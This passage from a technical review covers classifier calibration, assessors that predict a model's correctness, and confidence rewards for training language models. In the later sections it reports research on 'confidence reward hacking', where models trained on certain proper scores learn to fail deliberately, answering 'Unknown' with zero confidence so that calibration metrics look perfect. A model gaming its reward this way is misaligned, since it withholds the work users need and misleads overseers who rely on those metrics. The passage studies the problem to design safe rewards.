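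Isotonic regression is a slight exception because it can change AUROC by creating ties, each of which counts as half a correct ordering. Ties lower AUROC if most of the tied pairs were in the right order and raise it if most were in the wrong order. Manokhin states that no non-decreasing function can change AUROC, but the proof omits ties. Isotonic regression can tie a wrongly ordered pair but can never put it in the right order.

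The limit on resolution is stricter. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that no function of the outputs can lower refinement error, even if it changes their order. Separating cases that share an output requires information that the output does not contain. For example, undoing the swap of assessor B's outputs in the previous section would raise AUROC but leave resolution unchanged.

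A recalibration function can, however, destroy resolution. The easiest way to calibrate any assessor is to replace all its outputs with the overall success rate, which turns it into an assessor like A. Berta and colleagues therefore judge recalibration methods by how much they lower a proper score. Recalibration cannot lower refinement error, so any reduction in the expected score must come from better calibration, and any loss of resolution raises the score.

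### What recalibration does in practice

Manokhin sorts 21 classifiers by calibration and discrimination, using results on 30 two-class tasks. The decomposition of the Brier score motivates this approach, but Manokhin measures calibration with Spiegelhalter's Z and discrimination with AUROC, neither of which needs bins. Z compares the actual Brier score with the one expected if every stated probability were correct, and values beyond 1.96 in either direction indicate miscalibration at the 5% significance level. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in Z. Using the Brier resolution term instead of AUROC changed the category of only two classifiers.

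The table covers three popular programs that build a classifier from many decision trees. The last two columns give the average effect of Venn–Abers recalibration, a variant of isotonic regression that fits the data twice for each new case, once with each label the case could have.

| Program | Average size of Z | Tests showing miscalibration | Change in logarithmic loss | Change in Brier score |
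|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.88 | 40% | +2.1% | +2.2% |
| LightGBM | 5.61 | 81% | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| XGBoost | 8.70 | 97% | −12.6% | −5.0% |

Another of Manokhin's tables gives XGBoost's reduction in logarithmic loss as 10.8%, but with either figure, recalibration helped the two badly calibrated programs and harmed CatBoost. CatBoost's Z moved 32% closer to zero even though both of its losses rose, so someone checking only Z would have concluded that recalibration had helped.

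Manokhin attributes the harm to noise from the recalibration step, but training on fewer cases may also have caused it. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, the source of these results, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) took the recalibration cases out of the training data. They warn that this makes it hard to separate the effect of recalibration from the effect of the smaller training set. A developer with a fixed number of correctness labels would likewise have fewer for training after setting some aside for recalibration.

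Of the 21 classifiers, the one that always output the base rate was the best calibrated on average, but it ranked last on AUROC. Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% on average but slightly raised the logarithmic loss. Wrong outputs of exactly 0 or 1 would cause such an increase.

CalArena avoids the problem of the smaller training set by applying every method to the same stored predictions, in nearly 2,000 experiments. For two-class problems, Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a related quadratic method did best overall. Methods that sort outputs into bins did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. The benefit of recalibrating varied widely. Unadjusted image classifiers beat fewer than 20% of the recalibration methods, while unadjusted predictions from older kinds of tabular model beat about half. None of these tests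 used assessors, but an assessor is a two-class classifier, so a developer has reason to start with Platt scaling or beta calibration and to check on further held-out data that the loss falls.

### Regularisation and calibration penalties

Regularisation acts during training instead of afterwards. Its commonest form, weight decay, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, which keeps the logits small and the outputs less sharp. Suppose an assessor has separated its training cases and gives each correct label a logit of s. With a penalty of (λ/2)s², training minimises

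ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (λ/2)s².

With no penalty, s grows without limit. With λ = 0.001 it stops where the assessor's output is 0.995, with λ = 0.01 at 0.97, and with λ = 0.1 at 0.84. If the success rate on similar new cases is 0.9, the first two settings make the assessor overconfident and the third makes it underconfident. Setting λ to about 0.045 would make the output match the success rate, but the training data alone are not enough to find that value.

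The training setting that gives the best calibration may not give the best resolution. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the point of best accuracy. Berta and colleagues analysed this mathematically for logistic regression on two Gaussian classes of equal size. In that model, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the vector's length sets the confidence. Calibration error and refinement error were generally lowest at different values of the regularisation strength λ. Choosing λ for the lowest refinement error and then rescaling the weights lowered the predicted logarithmic loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in others.

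Label smoothing reduces sharpness by changing the targets. With a smoothing level of 0.1, the assessor trains toward 0.95 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. Under a strictly proper loss, it learns 0.9p + 0.05 instead of the true success probability p, so a case with p = 0.99 gets 0.941. Berta and colleagues turned label smoothing off in one of their models because it makes the loss improper. They also cite a 2021 study by Wang, Feng and Zhang, in which changes to the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after.

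A more direct approach is to add a penalty for miscalibration itself. Adding μ times the miscalibration term to the Brier score gives

(1 + μ) × miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The true success probabilities still minimise this total, so the penalty doesn't harm an assessor that can learn them. It can make a less flexible assessor better calibrated but lower its resolution. Assessor C in the previous section had a miscalibration of 0.0208 and a resolution of 0.0225, while both were zero for assessor A. With any μ above about 0.08, training would select A over C.

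The penalty also has little effect where overconfidence is worst. If an assessor outputs 0.999 for a set of training cases and the base classifier is right on all of them, the assessor looks almost perfectly calibrated on that set, even if the classifier often fails on similar new cases. Detecting this overconfidence requires held-out cases, and a developer who has enough of them could instead use them to recalibrate C into assessor B.

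## Predicting the classifier's own score instead of its correctness

A correctness label is 1 whether the base classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. An assessor can preserve this difference by predicting the classifier's score. Let r be the probability that the base classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier puts the chance that a borrower repays at 0.7, r is 0.7 when the borrower repays and 0.3 when the borrower defaults. A scoring rule turns r into a score, which the assessor learns to predict for new cases. The assessor is therefore a regression model, usually trained to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores.

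The expected score matters to someone who uses the classifier's probabilities directly, such as a lender who sets interest rates from them. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same yes-or-no prediction but to very different rates.

The examples below treat higher scores as better, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues do, until the discussion returns to losses. The logarithmic score is then ln r, and the quadratic score is 1 − 2(1 − r)².

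### Training on one score to predict another

Training the assessor on the score of interest, the target, seems natural, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested an alternative. They trained the assessor on a different score, the proxy, and used a formula to convert its predictions into the target score. For example, a predicted logarithmic score of −0.51 implies an r of e^(−0.51), or 0.6, which converts to a quadratic score of 0.68.

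The experiments used ten two-class tabular datasets with between 10,885 and 500,000 rows, on subjects such as card fraud, diabetes and chess endgames. For each dataset, 255 models were trained using five tree-based methods with different settings, such as the depth and number of trees. Each model was trained on 70% of the rows and tested on the other 30%. Each model's result on each test instance became a row of assessor data containing the instance's features, a description of the model's configuration and the score. The assessor data was then split 70/30 by instance, so that all 255 results for an instance stayed on the same side.

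Training on the proxy counted as a win on a dataset if it gave a higher Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on the assessor's test set than direct training did, and the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Training on the logarithmic score beat direct training on 8 of the 10 datasets when the target was the quadratic score, and on 9 of 10 when it was the spherical score. These counts may be wins minus losses, in which case 8 could also mean nine wins and one loss.

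A high count can accompany a small gain. The text gives the size of only one average difference: using the spherical score to predict the quadratic one had a net score of −4 but lowered the correlation by only 0.006. The test sets were large enough to detect such differences. Even the smallest dataset supplied about 250,000 assessor test rows, though from only about 980 instances. If the bootstrap behind the confidence intervals resampled rows instead of instances, the intervals were too narrow, because results for the same instance tend to be similar.

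Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score helps because it emphasizes rare, confident mistakes. On most of the datasets, the base models seldom gave the true class a probability r below 0.2. The logarithmic scores for r = 0.1 and r = 0.01 differ by 2.3, about four times the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. The quadratic scores differ by 0.34, less than the 0.48 between 0.9 and 0.5. The exception was Higgs, a physics dataset where r was spread evenly around 0.5 and the logarithmic score was a poor proxy for the quadratic one.

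This explanation fits the histograms, but the study did not test it separately. In ten other datasets, where the base models predicted quantities instead of classes, the best proxy was a logistic error, which levels off for large mistakes. It had a net score of 8 for predicting squared error and 3 for absolute error. The proposed explanation for these datasets is the reverse, that squared error exaggerates outliers and the assessor's own squared loss then exaggerates them again.

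### What the rank correlation measures

All three classification scores rise with r, so they rank the actual results in the same order. Converting predictions from one score to another also preserves their order, as long as they stay within the possible range. An assessor trained on the logarithmic score therefore has the same Spearman correlation whichever of the three scores its predictions are converted to. In effect, the experiment compared three ways of ranking cases by r.

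A regression model can predict a logarithmic score above 0, which is outside the possible range. Such a prediction implies an r above 1, where the formula for the quadratic score turns downward. This may be why the results are asymmetric. The quadratic score beat direct training for the spherical target on 7 of 10 datasets, while the reverse had a net score of only −4.

The logarithmic score also needs clipping if any base model gives the true class a probability of 0. The worst score is −6.9 with a floor of 0.001 for r and −34.5 with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor is trained with squared error, the choice of floor can greatly change how much a few cases influence it.

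Rank correlation does not test whether the predicted values are right. Adding 0.3 to every predicted score would leave the correlation unchanged, even though every prediction would then be too high for a user who needs the score itself.

### Why converting an average gives the wrong value

An assessor trained with squared error predicts the average score of the cases it cannot tell apart. Converting that average to another scoring rule does not generally give the average score under that rule. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability r of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The average logarithmic score is −1.204, which converts to an r of 0.3 and a quadratic score of 0.02. The quadratic scores are actually 0.98 and −0.62, which average 0.18. For the spherical score, the conversion gives 0.39, but the true average is 0.55.

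The error can go in either direction. The table shows a classifier that always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, on groups of cases that differ in how likely the classifier is to be correct.

| Success probability | True average quadratic score | Converted from the average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

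Plotted against the logarithmic score, the quadratic score curves upward when r is below 0.5 and downward when r is above 0.5. The converted average is therefore too low if every r in a group is below 0.5, and too high if every r is above 0.5. The table has values on both sides of 0.5, so the direction of the error depends on how common each value is.

The two columns rank the four groups identically, so comparing the ranks of these group averages would not reveal the error. In other cases the order also changes. For example, if the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.71 every time, its average quadratic score is 0.83, better than the first row's 0.82, but its average logarithmic score is −0.342, worse than the first row's −0.325.

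A developer who needs accurate quadratic scores can train an assessor on them directly. If an assessor trained on the logarithmic score gives a better ranking, the developer can instead keep it and replace the conversion formula with a function fitted on held-out cases. For example, isotonic regression can map the assessor's predictions to the average quadratic scores observed for them.

### Why the guarantee of propriety does not carry over

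The guarantee for strictly proper rules holds when the rule scores the output of the model being trained. Here the rule scores the base classifier, which has already finished training. The assessor is trained to minimize the squared error of its predicted score, which is lowest when it predicts the average score, whether or not the rule that produced the score is proper.

When the target is the correctness label, the average is the success probability, and the squared error is the Brier score. The average of a score has a different meaning. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its chosen class a probability v and is right with probability p. Its expected score is

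p × S(v) + (1 − p) × S(1 − v),

where S is the scoring rule. A classifier that states 0.6 and is always right has an expected quadratic score of 0.68. So does one that states 0.9 and is right 81% of the time. A user who accepts answers with a success probability above 0.9 should accept the first classifier's answers and reject the second's, but the predicted score is the same for both.

With two classes, p can be recovered from v and the predicted score. If v = 0.9 and the predicted quadratic score is m, then p = (m + 0.62)/1.6. As v approaches 0.5, S(v) and S(1 − v) converge, and at 0.5 the predicted score carries no information about correctness. An assessor that predicts p avoids this problem, and substituting p and v into the expression above gives the expected value of any score. With more classes, p and v no longer determine the expected score, because a wrong answer can come with many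 different values of r.

### When an assessor can improve on the classifier's own estimate

A classifier's probabilities already imply an expected score. If a two-class classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predicted class, the implied expected Brier loss (lower is better) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If such predictions are right only 80% of the time, the actual expected loss is 0.17.

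*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a second model can predict a classifier's loss much better than the estimate implied by the classifier's own probabilities only if the classifier is miscalibrated on cases that the second model can identify from its inputs. If the second model's average squared error is lower by α, comparing the two estimates reveals a weighted calibration error of at least α/2. Conversely, a suitable calibration error of size β makes it possible to lower the squared error by at least β². The calibration error is weighted because a stated probability of 0.5 gives a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome, so miscalibration there does not affect the loss.

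They tested this on two tabular datasets, on credit defaults and bank marketing, using six types of base model and four types of loss predictor. The loss predictors' advantage grew with the base model's worst calibration error across 13 or 15 subgroups. A neural network loss predictor had almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests or neural networks, which were already well calibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the same theory to the loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the limit also holds for assessors that predict correctness.

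Information that a classifier lacks can show where it is miscalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere. The hospital also has doctors' observations and patients' histories, and the classifier may be miscalibrated on groups that only this information can identify.

### The true-class probability as a target

In an earlier method, Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, with squared error to predict r itself. They chose r, the probability of the true class, because it tends to be low when the classifier is wrong. The usual measure of confidence, the probability of the chosen class, is often high for wrong answers too because it is the largest of the classifier's probabilities.

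With K classes, the classifier is right if r is above 1/2, since no other class can have a higher probability, and wrong if r is below 1/K, since some other class must have a higher one. Between these limits, correctness also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the true class has 0.4, the classifier is right when the most probable other class has 0.3 and wrong when it has 0.5. With two classes the limits coincide, so r alone determines correctness.

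However, these guarantees apply to the actual r, which is unknown for a new case, not to a prediction of it. If r is 0.9 for 62.5% of similar cases and 0.1 for the rest, the best prediction is 0.6, even though 37.5% of the answers are wrong. The prediction is also not a success probability. For a calibrated two-class classifier that states 0.9, the average r is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A user who accepts only answers with a predicted r of at least 0.85 would reject these answers, even though 90% are right.

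Corbière and colleagues wanted to rank errors below correct answers, which does not require calibrated values. Their model, ConfidNet, adds five layers that take the base network's last internal features as input. After training these layers, they fine-tuned a copy of the earlier layers, leaving the base classifier unchanged. On all six combinations of dataset and network, ConfidNet ranked errors better than the probability of the chosen class did. AUROC rose only slightly, from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and from 85.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, measured with a focus on finding errors, rose from 45.4% to 49.9% on CIFAR-10.

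Training on correctness labels with the logarithmic score gave 48.0% on this second measure. Corbière and colleagues think r works better because it gives more detail about each case, which is useful when errors are scarce. They also tried dividing r by the probability of the chosen class, which makes the target 1 for every right answer. With this change, the result fell to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 50.5% to 51.4% on a street-scene dataset, where every pixel is a case and errors are plentiful.

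The scarcity of errors also affected the choice of training data. Training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% instead of the base classifier's own training set lowered its result on one set of handwritten digits from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the smaller set did not contain more errors. The held-out set gave a slightly better result on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones.

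### Later tests of failure prediction

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, extended ConfidNet to choose which of a model's own predictions to reuse as training labels, and again reported gains on every benchmark. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, independently compared ConfidNet with many other methods on six image datasets, and also tested changed conditions such as corrupted images and unfamiliar classes. No method consistently beat the probability the classifier gave its chosen class.

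The table shows their results for ordinary test images, using the same type of base network for both methods.

| Dataset | AUROC, chosen-class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet | ECE, chosen-class probability | ECE, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 94.2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 88.9% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CAMELYON (tissue images) | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 89.1% | 70.8% | 0.14 | 0.20 |

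ConfidNet did slightly better on the two CIFAR datasets, which its developers had also used, but much worse on the wildlife photographs. On the tissue images it ranked errors far better, but its probabilities were less well calibrated.

Jaeger and colleagues also object to judging such methods by AUROC alone, because a method can change the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking of its answers. They prefer to average the error rate among accepted answers over all thresholds. On CIFAR-100, this average was 7.3% for ConfidNet and 6.7% for a simpler method that averages the classifier's probabilities over 50 versions of the network, each with random units switched off. The simpler method had a lower AUROC, but its averaging made the classifier more accurate.

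Other tests gave similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced method that consistently beat the chosen-class probability across medical datasets. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of the methods predicts the classifier's loss, and another predicts its correctness. Most of the 18 were within 0.014 of the baseline's AUROC. The theory of Gollakota and colleagues would lead us to expect these results if the base classifiers were fairly well calibrated, though it concerns squared error, not ranking. Researchers still use ConfidNet as a comparison method, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still calls the chosen-class probability the canonical baseline.

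*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) returned to correctness labels to predict the errors of models that classify an image by matching it to one of several captions. Its assessor receives the image, the chosen caption and a summary of the alternatives. In their tests, training on correctness consistently beat predicting the model's loss, the opposite of the result for ConfidNet. One possible reason is that the caption-matching models had not trained on the labeled datasets, so errors were less scarce. Correctness labels are also more practical because a user may not know which loss the original developers used.

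However, Lafon and colleagues weight errors differently from right answers in the logarithmic loss, so the output that minimizes the loss is no longer the true probability. In a training batch where 90% of answers are right, the weight on each error is ln(1 + 9), or 2.3. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong would then get a predicted failure probability of about 20%. A user who needs a probability would have to recalibrate the output.

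## When the model that answers also predicts its own success

An assessor cannot change whether the base classifier is right, so it can lower only the second term of its expected Brier loss, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the true success probability and q is the stated one. A language model that gives both an answer and a confidence controls both terms, because a different answer has a different p. The first term is zero when p is either 1 or 0, and a wrong answer is much easier to produce than a right one.

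Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a question, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. We therefore reverse the sign of the scores in this section. The Brier reward is −(q − y)², and the logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

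### Why a proper score can reward failure

Suppose a model's best attempt at a question has a success probability of 0.6. If it gives that answer and states a confidence of 0.6, its expected Brier reward is −0.24. If it instead writes "Unknown", which counts as wrong, and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible, because the stated confidence matches the outcome exactly. Deliberately failing therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at every success probability strictly between 0 and 1. Even at 0.99, the expected reward for an honest attempt is −0.0099.

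If a few sampled responses happen to be wrong with a confidence of 0, they receive a higher reward than the honest attempts, and training makes them more common. The model can therefore learn to fail "deliberately" without any intention to do so. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

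The simplest remedy is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer. An honest attempt at p = 0.6 then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and the general formula is p − p(1 − p) = p². A deliberate error still earns 0, so an honest attempt is better whenever p is above 0. The remedy fails with the logarithmic score, because an honest attempt at p = 0.6 earns 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, and is better than a deliberate error only when p is above about 0.65. It also fails if the weight of the Brier score is doubled, because p − 2p(1 − p) is positive only when p is above 0.5.

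The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. In every column, a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

| Success probability | Brier alone | Logarithmic alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.50 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
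| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

### How large the correctness reward must be

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when the reward is the sum of the correctness reward and the Brier reward, the best confidence to state for any given answer is that answer's success probability. They also prove that among answers with honest confidences, the one most likely to be right earns the most on average. For example, answers with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, each stated with honest confidence, earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average.

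The proof extends to other scores. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and H the entropy of the scoring rule. An honest attempt earns λp − H(p) on average, with slope λ − H′(p). The formulas for the two losses in terms of H show that H′(p) is the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one when the stated probability is p. If this difference never exceeds λ, more accurate answers never earn less on average.

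For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of λ = 1 is just enough. Any score with a bounded difference works with a large enough λ. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed λ is enough. With λ = 1, the expected reward falls as the success probability p rises from 0 to about 0.27.

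### Training on the combined reward

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question needs facts from two paragraphs. To vary the uncertainty, they removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. They trained a comparison model with only the reward for correctness.

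The test questions from HotpotQA kept both relevant paragraphs. The unfamiliar tasks were six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
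| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every answer, so its ECE of 0.37 is just its error rate. Adding the Brier reward removed nearly all of this calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 62.1%. But the confidences separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. Stating 0.621 for every answer would give a model with the same accuracy a Brier score of 0.235, only slightly worse than the 0.21 in the table.

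Calibration carried over only partly to the unfamiliar tasks. The ECE of 0.21 was about half the original model's and lower than that of the separately trained confidence classifiers, but stated confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. The gain also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, the Brier reward lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

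The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the combined reward to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the model trained on correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also checked whether a model's confidences in competing answers were consistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences should add up to at most 1. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on less familiar datasets, so the model could be confident in contradictory answers.

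### General conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues allow the reward for a right answer to depend on the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a smooth reward encourages both honest confidence and the best available answer exactly when:

- f′(q) = (1 − q)w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q), for some weight function w that is never negative
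- f(q) is at least as large as g(q) as q approaches 0

The first condition is the usual one for a proper score. The second prevents deliberate failure. The expected reward for an honest attempt has slope f(p) − g(p), which is smallest near 0 because f never falls and g never rises, so it only needs to be checked there. If w is also positive everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimal report, and the expected reward strictly increases with the probability of success.

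Correctness plus the Brier score passes the test, with f and g both equal to 0 at q = 0. Doubling the Brier weight makes the reward fail, because f(0) drops to −1 while g(0) stays at 0. The logarithmic score also fails, because f falls without limit as q approaches 0. The plain correctness reward passes only in the weak sense, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

There is another way to see why the safe rewards work. Tan and colleagues start from a quiz proposed by Kalai and others, in which a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering pays when the success probability is above t. With t = 0.8, a wrong answer costs 4, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 1 on average by answering. Now suppose a model takes many such quizzes with different values of t, and its stated confidence q determines which it enters: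 it answers whenever t is below q. Adding up the quizzes with weight 2(1 − t) gives

- f(q) = ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)², from t = 0 to q
- g(q) = −∫ 2t dt = −q², from t = 0 to q

This equals the sum of the correctness and Brier rewards. A confidence of 0 means declining every quiz, which earns 0. An honest model enters only quizzes it expects to gain from, so its expected total cannot fall below 0. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a mixture of such quizzes, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers.

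Training a model to abstain at a single confidence threshold is a poor way to teach calibration. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when p, its probability of being correct, is above 0.5, so it needs to learn only whether p is above 0.5 for each question. When they later asked the trained model for confidences on HotpotQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31.

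### Deliberate failure in experiments

Damani and colleagues produced the predicted failure by taking the model they had trained for correctness and training it further with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0, so a developer who monitored only those two measures would have thought the model was perfect.

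They then tested the correctness reward plus the logarithmic score on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With so little information, its probability of success was seldom above 0.65. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the Brier score instead, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02.

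On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward caused no such collapse, and Damani and colleagues concluded that the problem might not arise in practice for many datasets. However, their test may have missed some collapse because the HotpotQA test questions kept both relevant paragraphs. The test therefore could not show whether the model had stopped trying on questions with missing paragraphs.

Tan and colleagues looked for selective failure by grouping questions by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, on a similar version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed. The table gives its accuracy.

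| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

With the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell by about 16% in relative terms on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. A larger drop on hard questions is expected, because failing raises the expected reward only where the success probability is low. The logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

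Such failures can be hard to notice because, as Tan and colleagues point out, overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on easy questions while abandoning hard ones. The severity varied by dataset. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both unsafe combinations reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath, where the model got about 95% of the easy problems right, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm. On HotpotQA with its paragraphs intact, each combination lowered accuracy by about a percentage point or less.

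A safe reward can still lead to lower accuracy. The hybrid reward described below met all the conditions but reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for correctness alone. The conditions compare honest attempts, but a model may start out overconfident. Under correctness plus Brier, an attempt with success probability p and stated confidence q earns 2pq − q² on average, which is negative when q is more than twice p. A model that states 0.95 on questions it gets right 40% of the time averages −0.14, so it would do better by failing on purpose and stating 0, which earns 0. Stating 0.4 would be better still, but the model may learn to fail before it learns to lower its confidence. The hybrid penalizes the same overconfidence more, averaging −0.85, which may help explain its low accuracy.

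### Making the logarithmic score safe

Clipping limits the logarithmic penalty but does not by itself remove the incentive to fail. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202. At full weight, a deliberate error stated with that confidence receives a reward of −0.005, which is still better than the −0.07 expected from an honest attempt at p = 0.6.

They therefore also tested the logarithmic score with a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The honest attempt at p = 0.6 then earns 0.6 − 0.19 × 0.673, or about 0.47. With this weight the second condition holds for all confidences above 1/203, which includes every confidence the model could state. Accuracy matched that of correctness-only training on every dataset.

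In general, if ε is the lowest confidence allowed, the weight must be no more than 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε). Lowering ε to 0.001 limits the weight to about 0.14. A developer who wants the model to distinguish very small probabilities must give the confidence score less weight relative to correctness. Shuford and colleagues described a score bounded in this way, a truncated logarithmic scoring system, in 1966.

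### Rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence

All rewards that meet the strict conditions have the same optimum, but they penalise departures from it differently. Tan and colleagues say a reward has an overconfidence bias if it always penalises overstating the success probability less than understating it by the same amount, and an underconfidence bias if it always penalises overstating more. The Brier score has neither bias, since its regret, (q − p)², is the same in both directions.

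They arrange their rewards in a range. At the overconfident end is the plain correctness reward, which puts no penalty on any confidence. Next come rewards whose weight function is largest near 0, then correctness plus Brier, then rewards whose weight function is largest near 1. At the underconfident end is the Brier–logarithmic hybrid, which earlier researchers proposed:

- f(q) = q
- g(q) = q + ln(1 − q)

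The hybrid score is the mixture that gives every quiz the same weight. It behaves like half the Brier reward at low confidences and like the logarithmic score at high ones. If the true probability is 0.7, the regret is 0.130 for stating 0.9 and 0.047 for stating 0.5. A model that is unsure of its own success probability therefore does better to err on the low side.

The trained models mostly followed this order. Tan and colleagues measured the difference between accuracy and average confidence for three small models. Models trained with rewards from the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident than the others. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after correctness-only training and slightly less overconfident under a reward close to the overconfident end. Correctness plus Brier and the hybrid both gave good calibration. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often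 gave responses in an invalid format. The strict rewards share the same optimum, so these differences show that training had not fully reached it. Similarly, the choice of weight function matters when an assessor cannot fit every group.

### Training only the confidence

A developer can also avoid deliberate failure by letting the reward affect only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer a question, then holds the answer fixed while the model generates a confidence from 0 to 10. It rewards the confidence with a clipped logarithmic score and trains only on the tokens that express it. The answer affects the updates only through whether it was marked correct, so the model is again in the position of an assessor.

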